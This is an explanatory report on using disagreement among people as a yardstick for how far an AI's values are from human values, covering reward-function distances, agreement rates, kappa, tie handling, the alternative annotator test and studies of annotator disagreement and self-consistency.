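# Using disagreement among humans to measure how far an AI's values are from human values

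## What it means to measure an AI's values against human differences

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions and values. To assess progress, researchers often put the same questions to people and to a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and measure how far apart the answers are. People also differ from each other, and those differences can serve as a yardstick. If a model's answers are no farther from a person's answers than another person's are, the model is within the human range on those questions. The human baseline is the set of differences between people used in this comparison.

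Much of the data on human differences comes from preference datasets and surveys. A preference dataset records people's judgements of AI outputs, usually which of two chatbot answers a person found better. The people who make these judgements, whether paid or volunteers, are called annotators. Companies train chatbots on these records, and researchers use them to test whether a model judges as people do. The World Values Survey (WVS) is an international survey on topics such as religion, family, politics and trust. Its seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, has about 95,000 respondents in some 65 countries.

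### Why a distance needs a scale

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function is the rule that gives each outcome its score. Suppose we could write one person's values as a reward function and an AI's goals as another. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that the obvious measure of the distance between them, the square root of the sum of squared differences in score across outcomes, means little. Multiplying every score in a function by a thousand leaves its ranking of all behaviour unchanged, yet the distance between the old and new functions is enormous. If all the scores are tiny, reversing their signs reverses the ranking, yet the distance between the two functions is close to zero.

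The usual remedy is to standardise both functions before comparing them. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance from 0 to 1 that ignores scale, shift and certain other differences that never change which behaviour is best. Two functions with quite different numbers can therefore be at distance zero. This is deliberate, because such functions lead to the same best behaviour, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains what the values mean for the newer STARC type of distance. Near 0 the two functions order behaviour in almost the same way, near 1 they order it in almost the opposite way, and near 0.5 they are unrelated. Almost all pairs of reward functions are at a distance near 0.5.

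That makes 0.6 a bad score, slightly worse than if the two were unrelated. It is much harder to say what 0.2 means. Skalse and colleagues prove that the number sets both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, which is the most one can lose when a machine pursues the wrong reward function. But their result requires comparing that function with the right one, which nobody has for a person.

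Simpler scores have the same problem. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) look at studies that replace human annotators with language models, and ask whether an F1 score of 0.6 would be enough to justify the replacement. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. They find no established threshold. Whether 0.6 is poor or excellent depends on how well a human annotator would have done on the same items.

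### The proposal

The simplest version of the proposal is a ratio of the typical distance between the AI and a person to the typical distance between two people. If the AI is 0.30 from people on some measure and people are 0.25 from each other, the ratio is 1.2, so the AI differs from people slightly more than they differ from one another. If people are 0.40 from each other, the same 0.30 gives a ratio of 0.75. Because the ratio has no units, researchers can compare a result from a survey with a result from a preference dataset.

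Another way to express the comparison is as a percentile, the share of people who are farther from the human average than the AI is. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, did this with 75 language models and 376 people in the United States. The models and people rated how important various qualities are in a well-functioning AI, and the researchers scored each by closeness to the average human profile. The median model was at the 60.6th percentile of the human distribution.

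Replacement tests apply the idea to annotation. Calderon and colleagues leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model or the omitted person comes closer to the remaining annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead replaces one human judgement with the model's and measures whether agreement within the panel drops. The test allows a small drop, in proportion to how much the people originally disagreed. *AltRA-Test* recommends using it only where human agreement is at least fair (a score of 0.2 or more), because where people's answers are close to random, a model that answers at random will also look human. This problem affects every version of the proposal.

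### Orderings, agreement and chance

Most studies can't get a reward function from a person, but they can get a preference ordering, which is a list of options from best to worst. One person might rank four chatbot answers A, B, C, D and another B, D, A, C. Four options make six pairs, and the two people order three of them differently (A and B, A and D, C and D). The normalized Kendall distance between two rankings is the share of pairs they put in opposite order, so here it is 3/6, or 0.5. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, and a ranking and its reverse have a distance of 1.

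Annotators usually pick between two answers rather than rank a long list. Researchers then report the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs on which two judges pick the same answer. If the judges compare every pair from one list and there are no ties, the agreement rate is one minus the normalized Kendall distance, so an agreement rate of 0.6 means a distance of 0.4. In a real preference dataset, the pairs come from many prompts, so the rate is an estimate from a sample of pairs.

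Judges can also have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no ranking fits all their choices. In *EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models judge each other's answers, five models had circular preferences in 5 to 15 percent of triples, and in 3 to 6 percent under a more structured judging procedure.

Agreement rates run high whenever one verdict is much commoner than the other. Suppose two annotators each label 90 percent of answers harmless and 10 percent harmful. If they labelled at random in those proportions they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

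κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 82 percent and the two annotators agree 85 percent of the time, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, which is hardly better than chance. If both verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50 percent, and agreeing 75 percent of the time gives a kappa of 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. The correction matters for the ratio because 85 percent agreement between humans may be a demanding baseline or hardly better than chance, depending on how common each verdict is.

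All these measures give every pair equal weight. Gleave and colleagues describe an example where this is misleading. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but a machine has learned to prefer A to C and C to B, so they disagree on one pair in three. As long as A is available, the machine picks it and the user is content. If A becomes unavailable, the machine picks C, the user's worst outcome. Two people who disagree on one pair in three may be in the same position, and the ratio would then be a reassuring 1.

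Judges may also agree for different reasons. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish differences in judgement from differences in how judges represent the thing being judged. In their example, early Earth-centred and Sun-centred models made similar predictions of where planets would appear in the sky, so two astronomers could give the same answers from incompatible pictures of the universe. An agreement rate measures only the answers. It is usually reasonable to assume that two people share some of the picture behind their answers, but that assumption is weaker for a person and an AI.

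### Four human distances

"How much people differ" can refer to at least four quantities, and they differ greatly in size.

The smallest human difference is usually between a person's answers to the same question asked twice. Self-consistency, the share of repeated questions to which someone gives the same answer, is rarely perfect, and this inconsistency also affects every comparison between different people. Models can also be inconsistent, depending on the task. Lau and colleagues found that most models ranked six broad themes almost identically on each run. In *EigenBench*, by contrast, one small model, GPT 4.1 Nano, chose the first answer both times in 42 percent of the pairs it saw in both orders.

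Most people would take the proposal to mean the distance between one person and another. A person's distance from a group average is smaller, because the average is in the middle of the group.

The distance between two group averages can be even smaller, because individual quirks cancel out. The averages of two random groups of 100 people from one population will typically be only a tenth as far apart as two individuals are. With large groups, such as two nations, the remaining distance is the real difference between the groups. (Some measures, such as the cultural fixation index, compare nations on all their answers rather than only the averages.) An AI may therefore be further from the average American than the average Canadian is, and still be closer than most Americans are.

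A comparison is misleading when it measures the AI in one of these ways and people in another. Researchers can easily do this by accident, because a model's answer often looks like one person's answer but behaves like an average of many people's.

### An AI at the human average

The size of that effect follows from a short calculation. Let people's positions on some question scatter around their mean with variance s², which is the average squared distance from the mean. One person stands at a distance u from the mean and another, picked independently, at a distance v, with minus signs for people below it. The squared distance between them is

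(u − v)² = u² − 2uv + v²

On average u² and v² each come to s², and the middle term comes to zero because the two people are independent. Two random people therefore differ by 2s² in expected squared distance, while a person differs from the mean by s². Now put an AI at distance d from the mean. By the same steps its expected squared distance from a random person is d² + s². Taking square roots to get back to ordinary distances, the ratio of the AI-to-person distance to the person-to-person distance is

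√((d² + s²) / 2s²)

If an AI is exactly at the mean, d is zero and the ratio is √½, or about 0.71, so the AI is closer to people, on average, than they are to each other. The ratio reaches 1 when d = s, meaning the AI is as far from the mean as a typical person is. The same holds for a whole questionnaire if s² is the sum of the variances of all the questions.

Suppose a large population answers a question on a scale from 1 to 10, and a fifth of the people choose each of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, the variance is 4, and the standard deviation s is 2. The expected squared distance between two random people's answers is 8, so a typical distance is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

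| The AI's answer | Distance from the mean | Typical distance from a person | Ratio | People farther from the mean than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 80% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 9 | 4 | 4.47 | 1.58 | 0% |

If the population were five people, the average would have to leave out pairs that match a person with himself. The distance in those pairs is zero, so including them lowers the average squared distance from 10 to 8 and makes the AI look worse than it is.

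For an AI that gives everyone the same answer, the lowest possible ratio is 0.71, not zero. A ratio of 0.9 puts the AI about 0.8 s from the mean, nearly as far as a typical person is.

Choices between two answers work much the same way. If 70 percent of people prefer the first answer, two random people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while an AI that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time. Calderon and colleagues prove a general version of this for their replacement test. The best possible judge predicts the majority vote, or the mean where the answers are numbers. It matches or beats each individual annotator on every item, and a person could equal its score only by always voting with the majority.

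In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked three models that were among the most advanced in June 2025 to rate the beauty of 347 images that people had already rated. An individual's ratings were closest to the human average, but they were closer to the models' ratings than to another individual's. Yet the models' average ratings were about 1.3 to 1.4 points above the human average on a nine-point scale. This systematic bias still fell within the range of human differences because people disagree so much about beauty.

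*Whose Values?* (2025) reports a model that came to agree with people more than they agreed with each other when labeling the values expressed in social media posts. People's labels correlated at 0.201 with another person's and at only 0.165 with GPT-4o's. After further training on labels that people agreed about, the model reached 0.294. The training made it better at predicting the consensus, which is different from acquiring anybody's values. Lau and colleagues interpret their own percentile with similar caution. They warn against concluding that models are "more human than humans", because the models gave regular, prototype-like answers while individuals are idiosyncratic.

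Removing a model's systematic bias before measuring may change whether it falls within the range of human differences. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had two models answer 15 attitude questions in the role of real respondents to a European survey, then measured how far each answer was from the one expected of a person with that background. In units of human variance, the squared distance was 0.808 for the real people, 0.829 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.773 for GPT-5-mini, which put Gemini slightly outside the human baseline. When the researchers subtracted each model's average shift on each question, the models' distances fell to 0.587 and 0.434, both well inside the baseline. Because the models were playing roles, these numbers measure how well they imitate people, not what they value. A study of values should arguably keep the shift, because a model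 that leans the same way with everyone differs from people in its values.

The percentile can also make an AI look much more or less unusual than the ratio does. On a single question with a bell-shaped spread of answers, about a third of people are farther from the mean than an AI at d = s. On a hundred unrelated questions of equal spread, almost everybody is at nearly the same distance from the mean, since each person is unusual on some questions and ordinary on others. An AI at 0.8 s is then closer to the mean than over 99 percent of people, and an AI at 1.2 s is farther than over 99 percent, though the ratio rises only from 0.91 to 1.10. Real answers are more correlated than this, so the percentile changes less sharply in practice, but on a long questionnaire a modest difference in distance can still produce a large difference in percentile.

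The average can also be an answer that nobody gives. If half of a population answers 1 and half answers 9, an AI that answers 5 is four points from every person. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) therefore compares models and groups of people as whole distributions. Its measure, a form of the 2-Wasserstein distance, adds the squared gap between the two averages to a term for the difference in spread. The distance between two large random samples of the same population is practically zero. An AI that always gives the mean answer matches the population's average but has no spread, so its distance from the population is s. In the example with the five answers, that distance is 2 points on the scale, even though the same AI had the best possible ratio, 0.71.

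## How often people agree when they judge chatbot answers

In a typical preference dataset, annotators choose between two answers to the same prompt, and in many studies they can also declare a tie. For example, the prompt might ask for help with a landlord who won't fix the heating, and the answers might be a short letter ready to send and a page about tenants' rights. Two people may disagree because one of them misread an answer or because they want different things from a chatbot, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

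Annotators agree more often than the 50 percent that random picks would give, though not by a wide margin. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *TaP* that agreement in earlier work was commonly between 60 and 75 percent. They cite, among others, the 2022 papers on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and on an early Anthropic assistant.

### How ties change the rate

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. The voters compared answers that six models gave to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged the same answers. Because GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first, the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie when its verdicts conflicted.

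| Question | Ties | Two people agree | GPT-4 and a person agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Counted as a third verdict | 63% | 66% |
| First | Left out | 81% | 85% |
| Follow-up | Counted as a third verdict | 67% | 66% |
| Follow-up | Left out | 82% | 85% |

Random verdicts would agree 33 percent of the time with ties counted and 50 percent without. The paper emphasises the results without ties, where GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time and people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. With ties counted, GPT-4's lead disappears on the follow-up questions. Leaving out ties removes about a third of the comparisons in every case, though not the same ones. For GPT-4, it also removes the pairs on which the model gave contradictory verdicts, a filter that was not applied to the people's votes.

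How ties are handled matters even more in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), where the same 209 pairs of answers can give a human baseline of 70, 77 or 92 percent. Trained in-house experts and members of the general public judged the pairs, which came from a Chinese model. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 percent of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5 percent. When the researchers left out ties, agreement rose to 77 percent and opposite verdicts to 6.5 percent. One group must have called the remaining 16.5 percent ties, so the researchers evidently left out only the other group's ties. If they had left out every pair that either group called a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did, agreement would have been 77/83.5, or 92 percent.

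Ties can be very common. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. Their choices matched a language model's scoring on 41 of the other 57 pairs, or 72 percent. Counting the ties as disagreements would lower the rate to 43 percent.

### Which pairs people judge

Agreement also depends on how different the two answers are. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70 percent of pairs when the answers came from models of similar quality, and on nearly all pairs when one model was much better. People presumably also agree with each other more when one model is much better, so the human baseline depends partly on which models are compared.

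Comparing human and AI agreement rates can mislead if the rates come from different pairs of answers. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with their experts 64 percent of the time, and they present this as a drop from the 70 percent agreement between the experts and the outsiders. But the 64 percent comes from 85 pairs selected mainly because the two human groups had disagreed on them, so the groups' agreement on those pairs must have been far below 70 percent. GPT-4 agreed with the outsiders on only 44 percent of the same pairs, so it was closer to the experts.

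In some recent datasets, the baseline agreement between people is very low. *AltRA-Test* reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.28 for MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. This is on the same scale as kappa, so if there were two equally common verdicts, people would agree 64 percent of the time. Agreement is 0.12 for preferences between generated images, 0.04 for generated videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech, which is practically chance.

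### What a 73 percent agreement rate can mean

Suppose people agree on 73 percent of pairs and there are no ties. This figure is compatible with very different patterns of disagreement.

Disagreement may be spread evenly. On every pair, each annotator gives the majority answer with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two people agree if both give the majority answer or both give the other one:

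p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This makes p about 0.84. A model that always gives the majority answer then agrees with a random person 84 percent of the time.

Disagreement may instead be concentrated, with everyone agreeing on 46 percent of the pairs and people splitting evenly on the other 54 percent. Two randomly chosen people would then agree on all of the unanimous pairs and, on average, half of the split ones, which again gives 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73. Any answer on a split pair matches half of the people, so no model could average more than 73 percent agreement with them.

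The rate at which people agree with each other gives only a range for a model's ceiling, which is the highest rate at which it can agree with a random person. Let x be the majority's lead on a pair of answers, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, so the majority's share is (1 + x)/2. Two random people agree on that pair with probability (1 + x²)/2, and a model that gives the majority answer agrees with a random person with probability (1 + x)/2. If two random people agree at an average rate of a across all pairs, the average of x² is 2a − 1. The ceiling depends on the average of x, which is between the average of x² and the square root of that average, so the ceiling is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

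| Two people agree | Lowest possible ceiling for a model | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 56% | 67% |
| 63% | 63% | 75% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 81% | 81% | 89% |

If a model also agrees with a random person 73 percent of the time, it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. If disagreement is spread evenly, the model gives the majority answer 84 percent of the time, like any single annotator. If disagreement is concentrated, the model has matched every unanimous judgement, which gives it the highest possible score.

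A score slightly below the human agreement rate of 73 percent is more worrying. Suppose the model scores 70 percent and disagreement is concentrated. The missing three points can only come from pairs on which everyone agrees, so the model must have picked the answer that everyone rejected on 6.5 percent of those pairs, which no person in this example ever does. Yet the model disagrees with people only 1.11 times as often as they disagree with each other (0.30/0.27).

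Three annotators, the number Jin and colleagues had, are too few to show whether disagreement is concentrated in some pairs of answers or spread evenly across them. When three people choose between two answers, either all three agree or exactly two do, so the rate at which two annotators agree determines how often all three do. If that rate is 73 percent, all three agree on 59.5 percent of pairs under both patterns. Collecting more labels per pair would help to distinguish them. With ten annotators, all ten would agree on 46 percent of pairs if disagreement is concentrated, but on only 17 percent if it is spread evenly.

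### Comparing a model with the majority

Many studies measure how often a model agrees with the majority label, but measure agreement among people in pairs. This favours the model, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. In the evenly spread example, two people agree 73 percent of the time, but a person agrees with the majority of three others 79 percent of the time, so 79 percent would be the fair baseline for a model's agreement with that majority.

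*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) gives an example of how much higher a model's agreement can look when it is compared with the majority instead of with individuals. People judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56 percent of the time, while a language model agreed with the human majority 72 percent of the time. But the majority contained only 65 percent of the annotators on average, so even a model that always sided with it would agree with an individual 65 percent of the time. If this model matched the majority equally often on close and lopsided pairs, it would agree with an individual on 0.72 × 0.65 + 0.28 × 0.35, or about 57 percent of pairs. The true figure is probably a little higher, since lopsided pairs tend to be easier, but much of the model's 16-point lead comes from comparing it with the majority.

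*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with 400 pairs of caregiver replies in conversations about dementia care. Kappa was 0.52 among three human raters and 0.64 between a model and the raters' majority. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) isolates the effect of using the majority label on a different task, in which three people sorted texts into categories. Chance-corrected agreement between models and people was 0.08 higher on average with the majority label than with individual labels, although the models' answers were the same. An increase that large would account for two thirds of the gap in the dementia study. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which compares models with the average of two expert ratings, warns against treating higher agreement of this kind as a sign that models outperform people.

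### Models agree with each other more than people do

In *TaP*, three doctoral students and six language models judged 300 pairs of Chinese answers, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 77 to 80 percent of the pairs. A student and a model agreed on 74 to 90 percent, with an average of 83. Two models agreed on 90 to 96 percent, with an average of 93.

Zheng and colleagues had found a similar pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots. With ties left out, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other 94 to 96 percent of the time and with visitors 83 to 87 percent. With ties counted, they agreed with each other 66 to 68 percent of the time and with visitors 53 to 64 percent.

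The models may agree with each other more than the students do because each model's judgments are more consistent, rather than because the models share a taste that people lack. Jin and colleagues had each model score both answers for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, repeated this with the order reversed, and averaged the scores. Averaging removes much of the noise in a model's verdict, but each student gave only one verdict.

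A rough calculation shows how much steadiness alone could explain. Ignore ties, and suppose that students and models all aim at the same majority answer, each with a fixed chance of hitting it. To produce the observed agreement within each group, the students must hit it 88 percent of the time and the models 96 percent. A student and a model should then agree on

0.88 × 0.96 + 0.12 × 0.04

or about 85 percent of pairs. The observed average was 83 percent, and a two-point difference is about the size of the sampling error for 300 pairs. These figures therefore give little sign of a shared taste peculiar to models.

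The agreement rate cannot reveal a consistent lean on pairs where people split evenly, though. On such a pair, a model agrees with half of the people whichever answer it picks. If all six models always pick the more cautious answer on these pairs, they agree perfectly with each other, but they agree with people exactly as often as if they had flipped coins.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed their replacement test, the alternative annotator test, to avoid several of these problems. It compares the model and each person on the same items and against the same people. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. For preference pairs, the procedure is:

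1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna. For each pair, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as Anna.
2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as Anna's, and how often Anna's is at least as high as the model's. Pairs on which they are level count for both.
3. Subtract a discount from Anna's figure, and test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than what remains. If it is, the model wins against Anna.
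4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The discount exists because models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers (untrained people recruited online).

Suppose Anna and the model are equally close to the others on 140 of 200 pairs, Anna is closer on 40, and the model is closer on 20. Ties count for both, so the model scores 160/200, or 80 percent, and Anna scores 180/200, or 90 percent. The discount for experts lowers Anna's score to 70 percent, and 200 pairs are enough to make the difference significant. The model therefore wins the comparison, even though Anna was closer on twice as many pairs.

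Without the discount, the test would be too strict for a comparison with the human range. A model would have to be demonstrably better than Anna to pass, so one that judged exactly as she does would nearly always fail. The size of the discount can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets, the models failed in nearly all cases below 0.05 and passed in nearly all cases above 0.3.

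With the suggested discounts and a plain prompt, at least one of six models passed on eight of the ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had seemed to do better than people in 2023. Calderon and colleagues used a subset of 120 items and counted ties as a third verdict. People agreed with each other 66 percent of the time. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, matched the majority on 68 percent of items but did not beat any of the three annotators. The subset had only about two votes per item, so when one person was left out, there was usually only one other to compare with. With so few and inconsistent votes, a model can fail for lack of evidence rather than because it is a worse judge.

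*AltRA-Test* reports results for newer models, using a test that does not need the same people to label every item. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. On MultiPref, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while replacing one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna lowered it to 0.24.

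Some evidence suggests that the newer test picks out good judges where a correct answer exists. One of its datasets consists of photographs with known contents, which the average person labels correctly 94 percent of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Researchers cannot check the test this way on preferences, because there is no independent answer key.

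### What passing shows about values

If a model passes on preference data, its choices are about as close to the other annotators' choices as a typical annotator's are, after the discount. A pass is better evidence than a comparison of two agreement rates measured on different sets of pairs, but a model can pass and still have values that differ from everyone's.

Suppose the annotators all agree on 100 pairs of answers, and a model matches them on 90 and picks the rejected answer on the other ten. The model's agreement rate is 90 percent and each person's is 100 percent, but with the discount for experts, the model passes. It would pass even if all ten pairs were about the same subject, such as how to respond to someone who threatens self-harm, because the test doesn't distinguish between scattered mistakes and a consistent departure from human judgement.

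A model may also pass the test with little judgement. When experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, they gave a 5 89 percent of the time. Of the six models Calderon and colleagues tested, only Mistral gave a similarly high share of 5s, and it did far better on the test than the others, which gave a 5 about 30 percent of the time. A model that always answered 5 would also pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare ratings to correct for this. Similarly, if most pairs in a safety dataset have an obviously better answer, a model can do well without judging the difficult ones as people do.

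Failing the test doesn't show that a model's values are alien either. *AltRA-Test* includes simulations in which a larger and a smaller group of annotators hold different views. A model that follows the larger group usually passes, and one that follows the smaller group rarely does when the larger group dominates. The second model agrees with some people but fails because there are too few of them in the pool. Running the test separately for each group can reveal this. On a dataset of safety judgements about chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the annotators, but three of them failed against the Latinx annotators.

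A stricter version of *AltRA-Test* fails a model if the model raises agreement within the panel by more than the margin. A model that always gives the majority answer can pass the ordinary test but fail this one, because its answers hide the variation among people. The ordinary test suits someone who needs a reliable label for each pair. The stricter version comes closer to testing whether a model is within the human range, although a model could still pass it with unusual choices that happen to leave overall agreement unchanged.

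All these results also depend on what the pairs are about. Zheng and colleagues say that their study emphasises helpfulness and largely neglects safety. In *TaP*, the models scored answers for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. An AI could match people's judgements on all of these and still differ from them about religion, punishment or the treatment of animals, because few of the pairs would reveal such a difference.

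## How much of the disagreement is error and how much is a difference in values

Some of the disagreement between annotators comes from careless or unstable answers, which make people look further apart than they are. Because the distance between people is the denominator of the ratio, these answers also make an AI look closer to people than it is.

Suppose people's real positions on a question have variance s², and errors in their answers add variance e². The expected squared distance between two people's answers is then 2(s² + e²). For an AI that always gives the same answer, at distance d from the mean, the expected squared distance from a person's answer is d² + s² + e². The ratio of the second distance to the first is 1 when d² = s² + e², whereas without error it would be 1 when d = s. If half of the observed variance is error, the AI can be 1.41 times as far from the mean as a typical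 person's real position and still disagree with people no more than they disagree with each other.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged which answer was better in each of about 10,000 pairs, and whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between a person's scores for the two answers as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

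Researchers studying two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, counted a pair of answers as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant rather than slight. They found that 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between annotators was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, measured by a version of kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size. The researchers restored pairs with high disagreement that the public release of HelpSteer2 had left out. A human baseline from the public release would have understated how much people disagree.

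The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten types. The shares below add up to about 160 percent because a pair can have several causes. The last column is this report's own rough classification.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% | Vague prompt |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% | Taste |
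| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Taste or background |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% | Mostly values |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% | Mostly not values |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Often values |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | Values or manner |
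| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Mistakes |

Response length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, annotators split over two models' answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Disagreement about values is easier to see in a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one answer objected to the practice and the other listed some methods.

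The four rows on refusals seem to describe the same pairs twice, once by the reason for refusing and once by whether both answers refused. If so, about 25 percent of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 4 percent in HelpSteer2 involve refusals. The share of disagreement that involves values therefore depends heavily on the prompts, and some of MultiPref's prompts come from a dataset about harmful requests.

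Many preference datasets contain few prompts that would reveal differences in values. For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers labelled 6,501 items from a widely used Anthropic dataset by the main human value in each. They assigned 68 percent to seeking information or to wisdom and knowledge, and only 3 percent to justice and human or animal rights.

Preferring short answers is a genuine preference, and a chatbot should probably respect it. But it would not be reassuring if an AI disagreed with people about cruelty no more often than they disagree with each other about bullet points.

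Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, but their taxonomy of causes is weak evidence against annotator error. Its "errors" are flaws in the chatbot's answers, such as a false statement that one annotator noticed and another missed. It has no category for an annotator who clicked carelessly, and since almost any two answers differ in length or format, a reader can usually find a sensible reason for a random choice. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa was 0.59 and 0.58).

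### Whether people repeat their own answers

A more direct way to find errors is to ask the same person the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated or nearly repeated questions in two existing datasets. They criticise reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on people's judgements, and argue that many of these judgements don't reflect a preference. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one survey to the next.

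One of their datasets comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

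Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts and called a person's two scores for a pair inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. The median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of pairs, and the median PluriHarms participant on 36.7 percent.

The PRISM figure is probably a poor measure of self-consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report two very different totals for PRISM at the same similarity threshold. In one, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent. In the other, 24,138 of 43,933 were (55 percent), and the median of 56.4 percent seems to come from this larger pool. PRISM contains about 30,000 scored answers to opening prompts, which would form roughly 42,000 to 44,000 pairs of rival answers to the same prompt. That is close to the size of the larger pool, which may therefore consist mainly of such pairs. If so, many of the pairs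 counted as inconsistent may only show people scoring a good answer higher than a bad one, for example 80 and 40, as the task requires.

The rate also stays between 54 and 55 percent whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. The similarity of the prompts should matter little if the differences are mainly between the answers, but if unstable judgement were the main cause, people should become more consistent as the prompts become more alike.

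The smaller pool has a milder form of the same problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 involved identical answers, and 44 of those also came from the same model. Among these 44, one participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, four confusion about the task and one a genuine but unsettled view. They didn't report how often people gave identical answers similar scores, so we know that large inconsistencies happen but not how common they are. Some may also reflect the setting, because the same greeting can look better next to a poor answer than next to a good one.

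The PluriHarms evidence is cleaner, but it rests on only seven pairs of prompts. One of the researchers judged that four of the pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of the children in danger. The other three pairs made the same request in different words. On those three, 71 percent of people's scores were within 15 points of each other, 12.5 percent were 16 to 30 points apart, and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart.

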